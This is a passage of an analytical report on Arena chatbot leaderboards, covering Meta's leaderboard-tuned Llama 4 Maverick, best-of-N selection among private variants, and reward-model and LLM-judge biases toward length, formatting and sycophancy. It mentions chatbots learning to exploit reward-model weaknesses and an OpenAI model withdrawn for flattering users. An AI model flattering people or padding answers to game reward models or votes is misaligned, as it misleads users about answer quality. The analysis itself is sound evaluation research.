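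Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with Arena's own. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation slightly in all four comparisons, for example from 0.768 to 0.808 with Arena's style-controlled ranking. Again, the interval for every change included zero, and agreement between two groups of voters doesn't measure ability. They recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together, because the difference shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

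A second, smaller test comes from Huang and colleagues, who measured how far each of their ten trained chatbots had closed the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version on 12 benchmarks. This progress had a correlation of 0.73 with the ordinary human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones, a difference that means nothing with only ten models. The correlation with the ordinary ratings also varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.95 for WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates chat answers, and 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

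The second round shows that style control doesn't cancel every gain that comes with longer answers. After the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the votes on its chatbot, it trained the chatbot further, and the chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's style-controlled score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. The original answers had often been too short to be useful, so the longer ones probably had better content. The chatbot may also have gained more from the extra length than the regression's average coefficient subtracted, as the French results for short answers would predict. Across all ten chatbots, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

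## The version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard

The regressions in the previous sections estimate the effect of style from battles between many models. In April 2025 Arena's voters judged two versions of one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, that wrote very differently. The version Meta had submitted to the site ranked second, while the one it released to the public ranked 32nd.

### Meta's claim of 1417 points

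On Saturday, April 5, 2025, Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, for anyone to download. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost of any model in its class, and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version".

The post disclosed that an experimental version had earned the score, but it did so within a claim about the model Meta was releasing, so readers could easily assume that the two were the same. The comparison with cost was also questionable. Providers charge for output by the token, so at the same price per token, a version that writes longer answers costs more per answer.

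Maverick scored 1417 on Arena, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than through other providers. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the difference remained even when people used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). On April 6, TechCrunch reported that Meta's materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

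Lambert called Meta's decision not to release the high-scoring model a major slight to its community. Willison told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that got it. Heise's article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concluded only that Meta appeared to have cheated a little. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's documentation, treats the 1417 figure as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in Meta's technical description of the model.

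Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to test the public version. By April 12 the public version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautioned that the differences in score between models were often marginal.

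Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a version optimized for chat that also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to providers that had not yet set the models up properly.

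### How the two versions wrote

The Decoder reported that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers and often used emoji. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how the experimental and public versions differed. They gave the public version the same prompts that the experimental version had answered on Arena. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each pair of answers on 40 traits, such as enthusiasm or formality. For each trait, it decided which answer showed more of it, or that the trait applied to neither answer or equally to both.

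The researchers multiplied two quantities to get a score for each trait. One is the share of pairs in which the judge chose one answer over the other. The other is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5

Here p is the share of those decided pairs in which the judge chose the experimental version. The product is the share of all pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the public version did. If the judge chose the experimental version in 90% of pairs, the public version in 5% and neither in 5%, the score would be 85 percentage points.

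Findeis and colleagues also used this method to compare chatbots from several developers with GPT-4o on 500 other Arena prompts. The next table shows the net difference in percentage points for Maverick and three of those chatbots. A positive number means the first model in the column heading showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Experimental Maverick vs public Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro vs GPT-4o | GPT-5 Chat vs GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Chat vs GPT-4o |
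|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | +97 | +74 | +23 | −85 |
| Bold and italic text | +96 | +71 | +69 | −50 |
| Enthusiastic tone | +95 | +36 | +11 | −14 |
| Actively engages the user | +95 | +25 | +53 | −1 |
| Compliments the question or prompt | +92 | +55 | +20 | −10 |
| Friendly tone | +92 | +48 | +26 | −18 |
| Casual language | +83 | +6 | +12 | +3 |
| Formal language | −37 | +17 | −6 | −39 |

The experimental version was more verbose than the public one in at least 97% of pairs and more complimentary in at least 92%. Ordinary commercial models can also differ this much in length and formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more verbose than GPT-4o by 74 points, and GPT-5.1 Chat less verbose by 85. The experimental version's tone was more unusual. In the three other comparisons, the gaps in enthusiasm and casual language were less than half as large. However, all the figures depend on the reference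 model, and the public Maverick may have been unusually plain.

The figures are less precise than they look. "More verbose" and "more concise" should have equal and opposite scores, but they scored +97 and −75, probably because the judge found neither answer concise in many pairs. The traits also overlap, since a friendly answer is likely to be enthusiastic. The judge rated several traits at once, so its overall assessment may have influenced each verdict. The researchers found strong agreement between Gemini and human labels, but two of the researchers had supplied the human labels.

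Press coverage often mentioned emoji, but they were not among the ten largest differences, so their score was at most +83. The model could still have used emoji often, because a pair in which neither answer contains emoji adds nothing to the score.

The two versions refused requests about equally often, with the experimental version refusing less by a net 2 points. Refusing had the largest effect on votes of any trait in the study by Movva and colleagues, but a difference in 2% of pairs can't explain much of the gap in rank. The experimental version also followed the requested output format less strictly, by 14 points, which could be a disadvantage to a user who asks for a single word or a fixed layout.

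### Whether the winning answers were accurate

In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the released battles was baffled that voters consistently preferred the experimental version's answers, which he found often incorrect and too long. His reading is some evidence against the possibility that voters chose this version because its answers were better as well as livelier.

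The measurements by Findeis and colleagues don't support the idea that the tuning made the model less accurate. Factual correctness was one of the 40 traits, and its score was not among the ten highest or the ten lowest, so it must lie between +1 and +83. The judge therefore found the experimental version's answers at least as accurate overall as the public version's. But a language model that judges accuracy from the text alone can miss errors and may give credit for extra detail.

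The reporter also compared the experimental version with other developers' models, which it faced in the released battles, while the judge compared it with the public Maverick. An answer could be less accurate than those of the other developers' models but more accurate than the public Maverick's. Neither source establishes how often voters chose a wrong answer over a right one. Measuring that would require checking the facts in a random sample of the battles, as Berkeley graduate students did for GPT-4-Turbo in the site's early study of vote quality.

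### How much of the gap style explains

The Decoder reported that with style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. The correction changes every model's score, so the 110-point drop from 1417 doesn't measure how much length and markdown contributed. The fall of three places is more informative. If length and markdown had been the only reasons for the experimental version's success, the correction should have moved it much closer to the public version.

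That comparison is incomplete because the public version's rank of 32nd came from the ranking without style control. If its answers were shorter and plainer than its rivals', style control would have raised its score while lowering the tuned version's, narrowing the gap between them.

Tone may account for some of the rest, because the experimental version also fell when the operators added tone and emoji to the correction. The average coefficients for tone imply only a modest gain from enthusiasm, but they come from models that differed much less in tone than the two Mavericks did, so they may be a poor guide here.

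The two versions could also have differed in ability, or the public version could have suffered from the setup problems that Al-Dahle described. On benchmarks the public version did better than its Arena rank would suggest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose to 50 when the company began accepting another wording of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Maverick did much worse on a test of long stories. With 120,000 tokens of text, it answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most Arena visitors don't submit texts that long, so this weakness probably had little effect on the votes.

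The episode is good evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's rank without releasing a better model to the public. It is weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from style. Isolating the effect of style would require the two versions to give the same information in different styles, and nobody outside Meta can run the experimental version to check whether they do.

### What is known about the tuning

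The model's full name on Arena was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The digits probably refer to March 26, ten days before the launch. Meta called the model "optimized for conversationality", while LMArena called it a model customized "to optimize for human preference". These descriptions differ slightly, because a developer could make a chatbot more conversational by training it on sample dialogues, without using votes or ratings.

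Meta described the training of Llama 4 Maverick only in general terms. The company discarded more than half of its example answers because Llama models had rated them as easy, and trained the model to imitate the rest. It then used reinforcement learning on harder prompts, followed by a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta credited this process with balancing the model's intelligence and conversational abilities. It didn't explain which steps or data differed for the experimental version.

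Meta may have trained this version against a reward model built from Arena votes. The company had ways to get such votes. It tested 27 private variants before the release, and a mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed developers to receive samples of up to 20% of the votes from their private tests. The site's operators have also released large public sets of votes. None of this shows that Meta trained on Arena votes.

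Ordinary preference data could have produced many of the same traits. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,000 answer pairs that human annotators had compared. The annotators tended to prefer longer, friendlier answers that used more bold text and engaged more with the user. Training can greatly amplify such preferences, as Zhang and colleagues found for formatting.

Casual language is harder to explain this way. MultiPref's annotators and PRISM's participants favoured formal language, but Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone. The experimental version's casual style is closer to what Arena's voters liked than to what people in the other two datasets liked. This is only a weak clue, because Meta had another reason to want a casual chatbot. It was putting Llama 4 into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, where people mostly write to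 friends.

Meta may have produced some of the style with a system prompt instead of further training. A prompt that asks for warm, detailed answers with plenty of emoji can change a chatbot's manner considerably. LMArena's September 2025 policy let developers choose a system prompt for models on the public leaderboard. The prompt Meta recommended to other users didn't reproduce the Arena style, but the experimental version could have used a different prompt.

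### The rules before and after

The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but this is debatable. The policy that LMSYS published in March 2024 limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use through a download, an API (a connection that lets other software use a model) or a public service. If that wording still applied in April 2025, a strict reading would have excluded the experimental version. But the operators decided which models to list, and they listed this one with "Experimental" in its name. They share responsibility for the result, although their statement blamed Meta.

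LMArena's later policies dealt with the problem in stages. The mid-2025 policy again limited the leaderboard to generally available models. Under that policy, if a developer released a model during a private test, LMArena would immediately begin evaluating it as a public model. By September 2025, LMArena was marking any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. A large difference between the tested and released versions would show up in the new votes, but the policy didn't yet require the two to be identical.

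Under Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, a developer who wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If Arena finds that the two models differ, it removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

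A more recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the requirement that the models be identical but drops the sentence that let developers choose a system prompt. The 30 days of access must now come through a download, a public API or a public service, so a developer can't satisfy the rule with a connection that only Arena can use.

Under these rules, Meta could have kept a score for the experimental version only by releasing it. That would have answered Willison's complaint that he couldn't use the model that earned the score. But the rules don't forbid tuning a model for voters, and a developer that does so must now release the tuned model to keep its score. This can cause other problems. Findeis and colleagues mention a model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT over concerns that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

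The Decoder wrote that other developers had probably also optimized their models for the leaderboard. Arena still lets developers test several variants privately before choosing which one to release.

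## How testing many private variants selects for what voters like

A developer that tests several variants on Arena before a launch can release whichever scored best. That variant's score will usually be well above the variants' average, for two reasons. Every score contains some luck, and the highest-scoring variant probably had more of it than the rest. Voters may also really like some variants more than others, in which case the developer has used live voters to find the most popular one. Further votes will average out the luck, but any real difference in popularity will remain.

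### Luck in the top score

Suppose a developer submits the same model 27 times under different codenames, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited votes would give. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 15 points with 10 to 22 with 50.

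It also depends on the number of votes. If a model faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its score is roughly 347 / √n points after n votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, and about 6 after 3,000. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

Economists call this problem the winner's curse, a term from auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates a field's value tends to win and pay too much. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the same effect on benchmarks with fixed questions, using two systems with identical true performance. Reporting the best of 3 attempts inflated a system's score by 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 50 by 4.0. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard has some of this bias even without private tests, because sorting models by score moves the luckier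 ones up.

The usual remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and score it with another. On Arena, votes cast after a model's release can serve as the second set. If the site adds them to the earlier votes, the excess due to luck shrinks gradually. In the example, it would fall from 20 points to 10 after 1,200 new votes and to 5 after a total of 3,600 new votes. If the site discarded the earlier votes, the excess would disappear at once.

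### A search carried out on voters

Now suppose that the 27 variants do differ. Some are more capable than others, which spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 12 points, and some have a more appealing style, which adds an independent spread of 16 points. The standard error is still 10. The standard deviation of the measured scores is then

√(12² + 16² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 points

and the best of the 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so about 23 points come from style, 13 from ability and 9 from luck. New votes would eventually remove the 9 points of luck. Style control would remove some of the 23 points from style, but only the part due to length and markdown, and not what the variant gained by being funnier or friendlier.

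These numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Choosing the top-scoring variant is best-of-n sampling, with whole chatbots in place of single answers and voters in place of the reward model. Anything that wins votes raises a variant's chance of selection, even if the developer doesn't know what voters like or intend to exploit it. Because people cast the votes, the advantage doesn't have to transfer from a reward model to people.

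Style could easily vary more than ability among the variants of one model, because they often share a base model and differ only in the last stages of training. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this late training changed formatting far more than it changed scores in mathematics and programming. But nobody has published measurements of how a developer's private variants differed.

### Counting the private variants

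*The Leaderboard Illusion* was the first large audit of private testing on the site. Its lead researchers worked for Cohere, and others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. According to their account, which Willison quotes, Cohere submitted a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024, and the researchers noticed that it seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models did. When they asked the operators about this in November, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. Cohere therefore had both a grievance and a commercial interest in the result.

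Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records omit private tests, so from January to March 2025 the researchers also used a script on the site to ask the two anonymous models in each of 5,864 battles to identify themselves. Asking this also kept the battles out of the ranking.

The script traced 64 private models to 10 developers. On the main leaderboard, Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that accept images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

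These counts depend on the names in the models' replies, which are not always reliable. For some of the 27 models attributed to Meta, the researchers had only one or two usable replies. An Nvidia model was also identified as Llama because it was built on Meta's model, so a similar model from another company could have been counted as Meta's. The counts could also be too low, because the researchers could not attribute 14 private models to any company, and a script that samples about 150 battles a day can miss variants.

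The count also doesn't show how Meta used its results. The abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, says that one provider tested 27 private variants before making public one model, which ranked second. The experimental Maverick did rank second, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't tell whether it scored highest of the 27, or by how much.

They also cite rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard as a sign that other developers tested variants in parallel. An experimental Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on November 20, and another experimental Gemini took it back a day later. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in a day, so it probably had the second one ready. This is weak evidence of selection, because a company can have two models ready without having picked either from a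 large batch.

### Who could test

The audit described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied this, saying that the site's rules on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. According to LMArena, large laboratories submitted more because they developed more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

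The nine tests show that Cohere had access to private testing by 2025, but not that every developer knew about it before then. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never submitted private variants before, and the four they counted on the main leaderboard came from their own experiments. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants. The earlier policy was public but evidently didn't spell this out, so a small laboratory could have read it without realizing that it could submit ten versions and release the best.

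LMArena also answered the charge of selective reporting in a statement quoted by Willison. It said it published a score only for the model that a developer released, so developers couldn't simply report the highest score from their tests. Willison replied that this missed the main point. A developer can release the variant that scored highest, and LMArena will then publish that score. The rule does prevent a developer from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, provided that the site checks that the released model is the one that earned the score.

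### How many points selection is worth

To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose average score was 1200. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above the result without private testing. In another simulation, a developer with several variants overtook a competitor that had submitted only one, even though the competitor's models were better on average.

LMArena's reply disputed an earlier claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. The simulation behind that figure drew scores from bell curves, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. The criticism is fair, since a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after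 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would fall to zero as new votes came in.

The later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates two cases. In the first, all variants are identical, so the only gain is luck. The paper approximates the gain as

σ × √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard error and N is the number of variants. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives 17.7 points. The approximation is too high for numbers this small, and the exact average for a bell curve is about 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree about luck, and a gain of 11 to 18 points from 50 tests is modest.

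In the second case, which Singh and colleagues consider more realistic, the variants also differ in true score. The spread in the formula then becomes √(σ_true² + σ²), where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true scores. With σ_true at 20 points, they estimate the gain from 50 variants at about 56 points. They add that this gain, unlike a gain from luck alone, doesn't vanish however many votes the site collects.

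Most of the gain is real in the sense that voters prefer the chosen variant, although "The Leaderboard Illusion" calls all of it a bias. Using the exact average for a bell curve, the gain is about 47 points, of which 43 come from true differences between the variants and 4 from luck. The chosen variant would keep those 43 points. LMArena makes this argument, saying that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

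In this argument, an improvement means anything that wins more votes. The best of 50 variants might win because it gives better answers, in which case private testing helped the developer choose a better model, or it might win because it flatters people. The 43-point gain would hold up equally well in new votes either way, so its size can't be used to tell why the variant won.

Selection also makes it harder to compare developers. A developer that tested 27 variants and released the most popular one had more chances to find an appealing style than a developer that tested a single model. Their scores correctly predict which released model voters will prefer, but are weak evidence of which developer has the better training methods.

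### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also tested selection on the live site in March 2025, using Cohere's Aya Vision models. In one test, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the operators. In the other, they submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both strong candidates for release. Each version did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

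| Model | Variants | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B | Identical | 1052 (+21/−22) | 1069 (+19/−23) | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B | Different | 1059 (+18/−23) | 1097 (+29/−25) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average if these are 95% intervals. But best-of-N selection takes advantage of this noise. A developer who always published the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model. Four models scored between the two copies, though LMArena saw no evidence that the published ranks would differ, since those ranks take the intervals into account.

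The second test gives better evidence about selection among real candidates. The 95% interval for the 38-point difference runs roughly from 4 to 72 points, so voters probably preferred one version, but how strongly is very uncertain. It's also impossible to tell from the scores whether they liked the winner for its content or its style.

### Training on Arena's data

A developer can also train its next model on the conversations its variants have on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Testing more variants brings in more data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

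LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large laboratories often had several of the best. It also disputed the figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share. It calculated a share of 40.9% for open models and said the lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The figures differ partly because the audit counted open-weight models separately from those with fully open-source licences.

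Access to one month's prompts may help a developer prepare for the next month's. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The share was 9% including prompts with nearly the same meaning.

To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three chatbots from the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The training sets contained 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, and the rest was Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each chatbot trained for 1,300 steps. The researchers then compared each one with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

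| Arena data in training (%) | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the site and might reflect overfitting, in which a model gets better at one test without getting better in general. They did little to optimize the training and thought developers with more data could gain more.

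GPT-4o, an LLM judge, chose the winners on ArenaHard in this experiment, without any human votes. LMArena objected that the result didn't support a claim about gains on its site. The researchers partly accepted this point in the NeurIPS abstract, which now describes the 112% gain as a gain on ArenaHard. The original abstract referred more loosely to "the arena distribution". The researchers defend ArenaHard as a stand-in because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But that figure describes rankings of a range of ordinary chatbots, and ArenaHard could be less reliable for chatbots trained on the site's own data.

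The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbots learned a style. They may have become better at the kinds of questions visitors ask, such as puzzles and coding problems, which MMLU hardly tests. If the Arena data contained answers from stronger models, imitating them could also have improved the content of the chatbots' answers. Or the chatbots may have learned to write longer answers with more formatting, which LLM judges tend to favour. Measuring the style of the three chatbots' answers, or correcting the win rates for style, would help separate these explanations.

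In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if tests and data helped models optimize for the preferences of millions of people. Arena has also presented private tests as a benefit to visitors, who get to try unreleased models.

### The rules in 2026

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ended with recommendations to the operators. The next table compares them with Arena's most recent policy.

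| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Developers receive private scores, with no requirement to publish them |
| Disclose how many variants each developer tested | No requirement |
| Set a strict limit on variants per developer | Multiple variants allowed, limited only by the site's capacity |
| Set clear, checkable rules for retiring models | Arena lists some possible reasons but reserves the right to retire models |
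| Choose battles to reduce statistical uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The last change came quickly. In June 2025, LMArena began listing models retired from battles. It has also changed how it chooses models for battles. In September 2025, it still favoured those with high or uncertain scores. Models now have equal chances of being chosen by default, though Arena can adjust the chances to protect the leaderboard's integrity or improve the visitor's experience.

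The rules on private variants have changed less. Developers can withdraw an anonymous model at any time before its score stabilizes. Once a model is public, neither the developer nor Arena can stop the test, and the score will be published. A developer can therefore avoid publishing a bad result only by learning of it before the release.

Arena's main protection against a lucky score is the "preliminary" label. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The rule it adopted has no minimum number of variants, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether votes from before the release remain in the final score.

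Arena can exclude earlier votes from a model's score. On July 12, 2026, according to its changelog, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four specialized leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena didn't give a reason in the entry or mention private testing. Doing the same for every model tested before its release would remove the luck that comes from picking the best of several scores, but precise results would take longer.

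It would not remove a real advantage in style that the developer found by testing variants. Willison asked for a footnote on each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release, which would at least make such a search visible. If all of a developer's variants scored well, he would see that as a sign of a strong family of models. A single high score among many mediocre ones would make him suspect that the developer had mainly tuned for the leaderboard. The current policy doesn't require that footnote.

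## Which features learned from reward models also moved people

When a developer tests variants on Arena, voters pick the winning style directly. A chatbot trained against a reward model learns from scores that stand in for people's judgments, and the public sees it only afterwards, so a style that scores well could leave people indifferent. Reward models scored length and formatting highly, though, and voters tended to favour both. This could have happened in three ways.

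### Copying, shared weakness or better content

The reward model may have copied a preference from its labels. If annotators liked lists, for example, the model would learn to score lists higher, and voters with similar preferences would then like the chatbot's lists. If so, annotators should have preferred answers with the feature in the training data, and people should still choose those answers over others with the same content.

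Training may instead have exploited a weakness in the reward model that people happen to share. Suppose a reward model scores confident answers highly although its labels hardly favoured them. The chatbot learns to sound confident, and voters are impressed too. In that case, the labels should show little or no preference for the feature, but both reward models and people should prefer answers that have it when the content is the same.

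A feature such as length or list formatting may instead win votes only because it accompanies better answers. A full explanation is longer than a sketchy one, and a six-step procedure suits a numbered list, so voters who cared only about content would still often choose long answers with lists. If that is the only reason, padding a finished answer or breaking it into bullet points should win no extra votes.

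Training labels can show whether a reward model copied a preference from people or shares a weakness with them. Matched pairs of answers, with the same content but only one with the feature, can show whether people like the feature itself or the content that usually comes with it. More than one explanation can apply. A reward model can copy a slight preference and exaggerate it, and readers may like a list partly because it is easier to follow.

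### The features side by side

The next table compares surrogates with live voters. For length, the reward models' figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), and the range for LLM judges comes from *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). The other surrogate figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who used matched pairs to test GPT-4 Turbo and six preference models. The ranges cover five of the six preference models and exclude the older chatbot Zephyr, which favoured neither bold text nor lists. All of these numbers are percentages of choices that went to the answer with more of the feature, so 50 means indifference. The voters' figures are win rates calculated from the regression coefficients in earlier sections. They assume two equally strong models, with one answer having a standard deviation more of the feature.

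| Feature | Reward and preference models | LLM judges | Chatbot Arena voters | Compar:IA voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | For (60) | Mixed (44 to 72) | Mildly for (56) | Slightly for (52) |
| Bold text | Strongly for (78 to 99) | Strongly for (90) | Barely for (50.5) | Slightly for (53) |
| Lists | Mostly for (51 to 94) | For (76) | Barely for (51) | Little or no effect (50) |
| Links | Mixed (27 to 85) | Strongly for (87) | Mildly for citations, in search only (55) | – |
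| Emoji | Mixed (15 to 97) | Strongly for (87) | No effect (50) | Barely for (51) |
| Tone | Mixed (29 to 85) | Strongly for (89) | Slightly for (53) | – |

The directions are comparable across the columns, but the strengths are not, because a matched pair isolates one feature in otherwise identical text, whereas voters compare answers that differ in many ways. The tone row also uses two different measures. The surrogates were tested on answers with and without what Zhang and colleagues call an affirmative tone, while the voters' figure compares very positive answers with neutral ones and depends on an assumed standard deviation.

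Preference models mostly favour the same direction as voters on length, bold text and lists. The models differ from one another on links, emoji and tone, so whether a chatbot learns to use emoji depends on which reward model its developer chooses. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured all three, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that people don't share its preference for emoji and links. In the Arena votes they counted, 1.20% of preferred answers and 1.08% of rejected ones contained links, a gap that could be due to chance.

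### When people judged the same answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs of answers to people and to surrogates for human judges (four reward models and three LLM judges). GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add a feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that any side effect of rewriting would be present in both. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

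The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, but people chose it in only 33.7% of the 89 pairs that produced a clear majority. People's preference for the shorter answer was not strong. The published agreement score implies that only about one verdict in six was unanimous, and majority voting makes a mild preference look stronger. If every annotator had a 39% chance of choosing the longer answer, majorities would choose it about 34% of the time.

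This seems to contradict the live votes, in which longer answers do better. One likely reason is that GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding, whereas a longer answer on Arena often contains more information. The annotators also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more closely than a typical voter. Better content may therefore explain much of the voters' preference for length, but it can't explain why the reward models scored padded answers higher.

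Copying the training labels doesn't explain the reward models' preference for longer answers well either. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, length had roughly the same relationship to the labels as to people's choices in the experiment, where the shorter answer usually won. The older datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied did favour longer answers, so reward models trained on those could plausibly have copied the preference. The newer reward models may have picked it up from the language models they were built on, or from other features that go with length.

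Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which padded, jargon-filled or vague answers lost. The share of choices that went to the longer answer fell to 45.2%, while the average score on RewardBench, the standard accuracy test, dropped by only about 0.9%. The reward models could apparently identify good answers without favoring length, at least for the kind of answers in RewardBench.

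Copying fits the results for structure much better. In the training sample, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. In the matched pairs, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. It is somewhat uncertain what the plain versions looked like, because the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, probably by mistake.

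People and the reward models differed on two other features. The reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, close to chance, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. A developer relying on these reward models would have no protection against a chatbot drifting into technical language. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. That comparison is less independent than the others, because the questions were about language-processing research and three of the researchers judged the answers themselves.

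The results for sycophancy depended on the type of surrogate. The LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' overall rate was slightly below people's, but they often made different choices on individual pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

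### Markdown and factual errors

Soumik tested markdown on its own by having five LLM judges compare the same content with formatting and as plain prose. To find out whether the judges' choices reflected an advantage that readers also noticed, he and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They saw the formatting as it would appear on screen and chose the answer they would rather read and use.

| Judge | Chose markdown (%) | Difference from people (percentage points) |
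|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | +27 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | −3 |

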